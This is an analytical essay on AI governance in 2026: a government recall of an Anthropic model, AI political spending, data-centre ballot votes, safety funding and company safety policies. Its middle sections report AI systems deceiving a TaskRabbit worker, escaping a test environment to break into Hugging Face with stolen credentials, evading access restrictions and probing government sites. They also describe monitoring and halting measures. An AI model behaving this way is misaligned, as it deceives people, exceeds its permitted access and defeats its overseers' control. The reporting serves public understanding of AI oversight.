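Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration had railed against licensing AI, but it began to prepare an order on testing such models before release. Officials invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May and cancelled it hours beforehand, after telephone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

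1. Security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is one of them.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

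The order also states that it authorises no compulsory licence. According to Tillipman, the earlier draft contained the same disclaimer but allowed 90 days. Accelerationists therefore got the window shortened to 30 days by a president they had helped to elect, but they could not stop the order.

Ten days later, the disclaimer meant much less. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' models. The Decoder reports that at least five more companies contacted senior officials over the next day.

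Officials spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate them from its other users in time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

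Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the reported method exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Two outside experts partly agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, had read Amazon's findings and said they concerned prompts that help defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

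The legal case was also weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself, so Anthropic may have exported nothing. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, but it applied to every foreigner. A Biden-era rule would have put the models' underlying files on the export list, but Trump officials had rescinded it in 2025. In the 1990s, the government had likewise relied on export rules to control encryption because it had no better statute.

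The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got approval for a general launch in July. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that Biden's order, which Trump had campaigned against, imposed much less on AI companies.

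### What moved the administration

These events are hard to explain with the persuasion view, because the officials involved did not recall Fable out of fear of extinction. An administration full of accelerationists' allies took a power that safety advocates had wanted, and three months later it attacked those advocates by name. In September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

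The officials behind the June order feared cyberattacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent most of all. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), he raised the alarm about the AI model Mythos early and helped get the order signed. His department is responsible for the financial system, which hackers could damage with such a model. The order covers only hacking ability, not biological weapons or loss of control, which worry the AI safety movement at least as much.

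Some observers suspect that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain limits, and the Defense Department had been trying to label it a supply-chain risk since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the recall the worst version of a licensing regime and said that nobody could tell whether safety or dislike had motivated it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. The treatment of OpenAI partly supports him, since officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later even though its president, Greg Brockman, is a major Trump donor. The dispute may still explain why officials demanded an immediate recall from Anthropic but negotiated with OpenAI.

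Amazon's role does not fit the interests view neatly, because a company that sells cloud services has reason to fear hackers, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models. Without knowing who the other five companies were, it is impossible to say whether competitors used the government against a rival. Just Security suggests a different interest, that the order gives industry and the White House more power together.

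The institutions view fits this case best. A new capability frightened the officials responsible for guarding against it, and they used the power most readily available to them. The safety movement contributed indirectly. CAISI had already made it normal for companies to let the government test models before release, and Anthropic, whose founders share many of the movement's concerns, chose to publicise what Mythos could do. If a less cautious company had built the first model with this capability, officials might have learned about it from an attack.

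The September campaign was probably an attempt to stop legislation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that opponents of regulation hoped to discredit concern about AI before it led to legislation. The campaign doesn't seem to have reduced that concern much. In a Politico poll soon after the campaign, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

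### The primary in Manhattan

Bores was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national rule, chose him as its first target. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave most of the network's money. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards, supported Bores.

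Reports of the spending differ mostly because of when and whom they counted:

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, six days before the vote | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen |
| Leading the Future and Public First only | $8.1 million | $13.1 million |
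| Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million |

The figures for the two networks are consistent with the $21.3 million total in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which comes from federal filings. The higher figure of $15 million may include some of Larsen's money.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, although his supporters spent about $5 million more than his opponents did. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but not for its policies, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and might have won anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The advertisements had made him nationally known, though losing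 candidates often make such claims. Legislators in other states may still have noticed mainly that he lost.

### Totals by camp and the November results

Gage, using a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, puts AI super PAC spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Stan reports $79 million across 68 seats, based on Molly White's tracker. Part of the gap probably comes from Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which totals $3.2 million in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports. White also counts a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on three Senate races, which Transformer's tracker may leave out. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million covers only the two main networks' spending on primaries.

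None of these totals shows what the industry raised. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million left, yet the tracker shows only $27.9 million spent on its side. The group moved over $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, and some of the original sum may have been pledges. The safety side's money is also hard to trace. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First and barred its use in elections, but such a donation can free other money for campaigns.

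Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats and lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in Congress, but the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Since the same network supported both with much the same message, the Democratic wave probably mattered more than AI.

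The populist groups reported the best record, saying that all 11 candidates they opposed had lost. Two groups each counted Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, whose defeat is the only one that the Democratic gains cannot explain.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. This figure overstates how many votes AI changed, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. It still explains why Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that pro-AI political spending achieved so little. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

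### Forty local votes out of forty-one

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 were in Ohio. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives a slightly lower number because it appeared the next day and counted towns.

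Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about electricity bills and wanted local control. Mahoney adds pollution to these concerns and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. In Texas, opposition to data centres reached statewide campaigns. According to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act, and the senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption projected to cost close to $3.3 billion.

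Populists won more directly than any other AI movement, and without a famous manifesto. Like the residents of Cambridge in 1976, they used powers that towns already had. But campaigners tend to put a question on the ballot where they expect to win, so their record of 40 out of 41 does not measure national opinion. A company refused by one town can build in another, and the votes do not regulate how anyone trains or tests a model. The votes will matter more if so many towns refuse that companies run short of sites.

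### Disclosure laws, and a recall without a statute

The AI safety movement has had a limited effect on legislation. California and New York probably would not have passed their disclosure laws without it, but both states dropped the power to block model releases. The movement's persuasion put the subject on the agenda, and company interests explain the cuts, because the final laws required little that the largest companies were unwilling to accept. Accelerationists have been better at weakening rules than at passing their own, since Congress has still not overridden the states' AI laws. Pause campaigners have only a bill, while ethics advocates have older, narrower laws on particular uses of AI. National-security officials took the strongest action against a model, though no statute provided for it.

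Two kinds of evidence could change this assessment. The first is the names of the five companies that called officials in June and the Commerce Department's record of that day, which would show whether fear or rivalry led to the recall. The second is what the new Congress does. If it passes a safety law that leaves state laws in force while Leading the Future still has $20 million to spend, the interests view will need revising. If it overrides California and New York in exchange for weaker federal disclosure rules, the safety movement's main achievement will have lasted only a few years.

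## AI movements, funding and safety practice inside companies

California and New York now require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, and people in or near the AI safety movement wrote the first ones. Observers disagree about whether the movement changed how companies train and release models, or only gave them words to describe precautions that accidents, customers and lawyers would have forced them to take anyway.

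### Where the money went

Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a handful of donors paid for most work on catastrophic risk from AI. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism whose money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

| Year | Main source | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
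| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with Moskovitz and others | Anthropic (investment) | $124 million |
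| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX, with others | Anthropic (investment) | $580 million |
| 2024 | The Audacious Project, a donors' group with no special tie to the movement | METR | $17 million |

Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main foundation, had spent a little over $300 million on AI safety. Before collapsing in a fraud scandal, FTX, the movement's best-known donor, invested about $500 million in Anthropic alone. An investor wants the company to grow, whereas a university researcher owes a donor little once the grant runs out.

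Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit of its OpenAI grant to come from the partnership, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked for the foundation, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The directors had little power once the employees and the main investor opposed them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

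### How donors created a profession

Donors had more lasting influence through the people whose training they funded. When a field has almost no jobs, a donor who pays for courses, fellowships and small research groups can persuade people who would otherwise have done something else to spend several years on it. They publish, meet one another and learn what has already been tried. If a shock then makes governments and companies want specialists within months, these people already have the right experience.

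Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of safety at its new AI institute, now called CAISI. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown center, and Ben Buchanan, who worked there, later advised the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy also paid for the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

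These specialists resemble Peter Haas's epistemic communities, whose members enter government and make their way of seeing a problem routine. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) take a more critical view in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied how this community forms its epistemic culture, the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge, in four places: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that the community's claims mix moral conviction with evidence. Because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy groups, its ideas keep reaching public debate.

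The study explains how the community sustains itself, but it is less useful for judging whether the community is right. The biologists behind the NIH guidelines were also a close-knit group, and they changed their minds when the evidence changed. Forecasts are harder to correct than laboratory results, but one of this community's old warnings, that a model might break out of its makers' test environment, has since come true.

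Governments would have hired people to test AI models in 2023 even if no donor had funded AI safety. They would probably have hired more people from computer security and AI ethics, and tested models more for bias and hacking and less for the ability to act on their own.

### From an argument to a test

Early writers on AI risk argued about systems that did not exist, so nobody could check their claims. Around 2022 Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, began testing such claims with experiments at Christiano's center. Her group tried to find out whether a model could get money, copy itself to another computer and avoid being shut down. OpenAI let the group try an early version of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In the best-known trial, the model, with some help from the researchers, got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and told the worker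 that it had poor eyesight. The group concluded that the model could not yet copy itself without help. Later that year the group became METR, a separate non-profit.

In September 2023 Anthropic made such tests part of a frontier safety policy, meaning a company's published rules on what safeguards its most capable models need before further training or release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy borrowed the idea of numbered levels from biological laboratories. It worked like this:

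1. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon.
2. It tests for those abilities during training and before release.
3. If a model has one, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company must strengthen its safeguards against theft and misuse.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training until they are.

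METR published its own guide to such policies the same month. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that limited the release or development of models according to risk, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies and would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below limits the companies had set.

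| Step | What it bound companies to | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of GPT-4, 2023 | Nothing; OpenAI could refuse the next time | OpenAI made such tests routine but sometimes rushed them |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A promise that Anthropic could rewrite | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training on its own |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | A promise that OpenAI could rewrite | In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust the rules if a rival was less careful |
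| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A public promise with no penalty | Several companies missed the deadline of February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | A legal duty to test the most powerful models and reduce serious risks | The European Commission could not impose fines for the first year |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A legal duty to publish a policy and follow it | Companies may still rewrite the policy if they publish their reasons |

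Outside testing became routine. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR and two other groups among the testers of its o3 model. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR complained that it had little time to test o3 and said that testing before release was not enough by itself.

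OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened the promise that could have put them at the greatest disadvantage, and both did so with their rivals in mind. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, describes OpenAI's assurance that it would not use the new clause allowing such adjustments lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Anthropic said it changed its promise because stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. That may be true, but the same reasoning applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

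The best evidence that these policies changed conduct comes from May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. OpenAI took similar measures with a new product that July. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" dangerous abilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. No accident had occurred, SB 53 was not yet law, and customers were not asking for filters on biology questions. The remaining rival explanation is fear of lawsuits after an attack, but companies that took fewer precautions faced the same risk.

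### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. That month OpenAI also said it had to cut off its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after the model got round restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed.

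On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the break-in and the company's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, confirmed the rating, which means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

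Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Forlini writes that this committed OpenAI to pausing. The accident and the rule therefore led to the same decision within a few weeks, and OpenAI's statements do not make clear which one prompted it. Reporters heard that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar statement. However, OpenAI's own post mentions Hugging Face first, and a company facing a scandal has an obvious reason to describe its response as planned policy.

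The accident is enough to explain the general tightening, since any company whose software had broken into another firm would have sealed off its test environments. It explains less well why OpenAI kept its strictest isolation for Astra and cyber work, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Those measures follow the rating. The law probably did not require them, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its Californian and European duties, covers models it has released and only some internal uses. Customers had little reason to demand them either, since work on products went on as usual. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

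OpenAI began the second pause after an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter on the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes lawmakers and technology experts pressing the laboratories to slow down. The White House did not join them, and Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

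OpenAI's two pauses totalled about 20 days and covered only part of its work, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months. Anthropic did not pause, saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to do so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping and that the leading laboratories had all settled on the milder word "pacing". They adopted the word around the same time as safety experts who signed a public letter after the hack. In this case, the movement seems to have influenced vocabulary more than policy.

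### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants had used them for decades before AI safety researchers began recommending them. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

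The failure of 20 September shows how safety cases can help. In its safety case for that run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Because engineers had written down the first assumption, they could see at once which other runs relied on it, and OpenAI paused those as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes further changes. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

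The movement can take credit for bringing safety cases to AI, but accidents determined the timing. A nuclear safety case is binding because a regulator can reject it, and the AI version has no such regulator. OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Evaluators with desks in the office

METR's access to AI companies has grown considerably since 2023. In its *Frontier Risk Report* for early 2026, METR used the companies' unreleased models to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge. The companies decided what confidential information METR could publish. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. In May METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, and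 a second version of the review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* cited the precedent of supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. The next month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR such access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can remove certain confidential details.

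The first large report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is independent.

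OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for publication to be delayed, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The movement contributed more to embedded evaluators than to any other change in 2026, having founded and trained the groups that the companies let in. Other pressures affected the timing: the summer's accidents had damaged trust in the laboratories, and companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside evaluators. No American law required companies to embed evaluators. California's legislators had cut independent audits from SB 53, and a year later Anthropic accepted something similar on terms that it can withdraw.

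### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

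The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

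Outsiders cannot settle this without the messages that OpenAI investigated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats it as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which fits both accounts. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that it was not trying to keep METR out, but it may have wanted contact to go only through channels it controls. Either way, the case shows a weakness in the movement's method. Donors helped train researchers whose loyalties extend beyond their employer, but the employer can still dismiss them. The movement could apply pressure only through publicity, which did not get the three researchers reinstated.

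### Too close to restrain the companies

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The funding record gives some support to the first charge. Several of the movement's richest supporters invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who once ran the movement's largest foundation, went to work there in 2025. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) goes further in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, claiming that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the philosophy to justify hoarding wealth. This claim is harder to test because it concerns motives.

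Closeness to AI companies matters most in the case of METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and better conduct on either side would not fix that. But the article appeared before METR's November report, in which METR disclosed how much Anthropic had removed. That disclosure suggests METR was not only trying to please Anthropic.

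A second criticism is that the movement sped up the race it feared. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known early writer, had done more than anyone to accelerate the field, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind raise money. Altman was teasing an opponent, but his claim roughly fits the history. Without the movement, Google's researchers would still have published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and some company would eventually have scaled it up. The movement probably made this happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

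Insiders reply that they get companies to adopt safeguards. Their best evidence is that frontier safety policies spread from one company in September 2023 to 16 signatories eight months later, before any law required them. Open letters and protests have not achieved a comparable change. However, companies later withdrew their most demanding promises, and the insiders could not stop them. Some insiders also own shares whose value depends on the company staying competitive, so even if they are honest, they may judge the trade-off differently from people who own none.

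### Precautions that were ready in time

The institutions view explains when most changes in 2026 happened, because they came shortly after an accident or an official's demand. It does not explain their content. When OpenAI's agents escaped, the company already had a hacking threshold, a rule attached to it and an evaluator it could call, and all three came largely from work that the movement had begun or funded. The interests view explains which promises lasted. Companies kept tests and disclosure, which put them at little disadvantage to rivals, and rewrote the clauses that might have made them stop while rivals continued. The movement therefore changed company practice, but mostly in ways that did little competitive harm.

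OpenAI's internal discussions between the break-in and 18 August would show whether Astra's rating alone would have stopped any training. A clearer test would be a company delaying a model under its own policy, without an accident or official request to prompt it, when a rival was about to overtake it. The releases of May and July 2025 came close, but Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without giving up their competitive positions.

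## What the record predicts for AI, and whether the comparison holds

OpenAI used a ready-made hacking threshold in 2026 much as WhatsApp had used a finished encryption protocol. Such similarities suggest that the history of earlier technologies could predict what AI movements will achieve. The dispute is over whether AI is similar enough to them for such predictions to hold, and whether so few cases can support any prediction.

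### What scholars have taken from earlier technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares generative AI with four technologies. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, identified features that had made each one easier or harder to govern, then considered which of those features AI might share.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Military and civilian uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control | When it could guide AI policy |
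|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | If AI poses little risk |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly as a warning |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | If AI is dangerous but many people can build it |

President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer thinks governments limited their spread partly because they agreed on the danger and partly because they could monitor fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. American officials had nothing comparable to monitor when they tried to contain encryption, and the software spread anyway. Vermeer therefore warns against AI rules that depend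 on controlling software or that set national security against the sales of American companies.

Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so the sample reflects which comparisons were popular. The emphasis on consensus is also hard to test. Vermeer credits the NSA's early success with cryptographers to an agreement about the agency's legitimate interests, but researchers could ignore the resulting review without penalty, so the agreement may have held only because they had to do so little. AI also may not stay in one row of the table, because a model that is very expensive to train becomes cheap to use and modify once its maker publishes the files.

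Vermeer wrote that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to work without agreement on the risks, and that even many signatories of the 2023 pause letter had ignored it. An incident that made the public acutely aware of the danger might change that. The break-in at Hugging Face was at least a small incident of this kind. Afterward, only one company paused part of its work, and no government ordered a halt. This fits the forecast fairly well, although a worse accident might have had a larger effect.

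Vermeer's list omits genetically modified crops. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", describes them in terms that fit AI equally well: a long-awaited technology, built mostly by American companies with help from public research money, which most scientists and policy elites think is safe while some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. Yet Europe rejected these crops while the United States did not, even though the description fit them in both places. A similarity between two technologies therefore can't predict the outcome unless it includes who sells the product and who can block it. Expert opinion also differs between the two cases, since most biologists thought modified crops were safe to eat, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that their own technology might cause human extinction.

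Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them for AI. Some study the first attempts to control the atom, and others look at strategy between rival powers, international bodies or the safety of power stations. Hatz found that these works seldom depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike, because scholars use the nuclear case in three other ways:

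1. To borrow concepts. One group adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to suggest that rival powers might deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.
2. To learn what fails. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, so the philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
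3. To make bold proposals respectable. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international body. Scholars who want similar control over AI can point out that serious people once discussed such a thing.

This explains well why people use the analogy, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would suit AI. Hatz also included only works that engaged closely with the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which left out anyone who had examined the comparison and abandoned it. The review shows how scholars use the analogy but does not test whether their advice was good.

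History has already influenced one AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts who advised California's governor after the veto of SB 1047, defends historical comparison as a method. It describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data while governments were considering rules, but adds that AI companies need not have the same motives. Examples of companies hiding evidence support disclosure, which the report recommends and SB 53 requires. If the experts had started with key escrow, they might have worried more about governments asking for too much. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which studies how to make AI rules and standards fit together, depends less on the choice of example because it examines nanotechnology, environmental sustainability, telecommunications and the internet under the same four headings.

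### Five predictions and a check on each

Vermeer and Hatz focus mainly on which institutions worked. The histories of encryption, the internet, biotechnology and crypto-assets also support some predictions about movements. These predictions are easier to test as if-then statements.

| If | Then | Earlier cases | AI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement's demand has an industry ally | It passes more often | The end of key escrow; the defeat of SOPA | California's SB 53 |
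| A demand becomes law | The law keeps the part that companies can live with | The 2000 encryption export rules; the GENIUS Act | New York's RAISE Act |
| Engineers or funders build a norm into tools or grant conditions | It lasts longer than a promise | Encrypted web connections; the NIH guidelines | Anthropic's promise to stop training |
| A shock alarms officials or companies | They reach for a proposal that somebody has already written | The spread of encryption after Snowden | OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in |
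| A movement wins a legal rule | Its opponents reopen it | Section 230; European rules on modified crops | Federal bills to override state AI laws |

SB 53 passed with Anthropic's endorsement, after SB 1047 failed with only lukewarm support from the company. That fits the prediction about allies, but SB 53 also required much less, so the endorsement may have mattered little. Large AI companies were on the losing side of the Senate's 99–1 vote against overriding state AI laws, which is a reason not to rely on the prediction too much. An ally seems to help most when there is no well-organised opposition.

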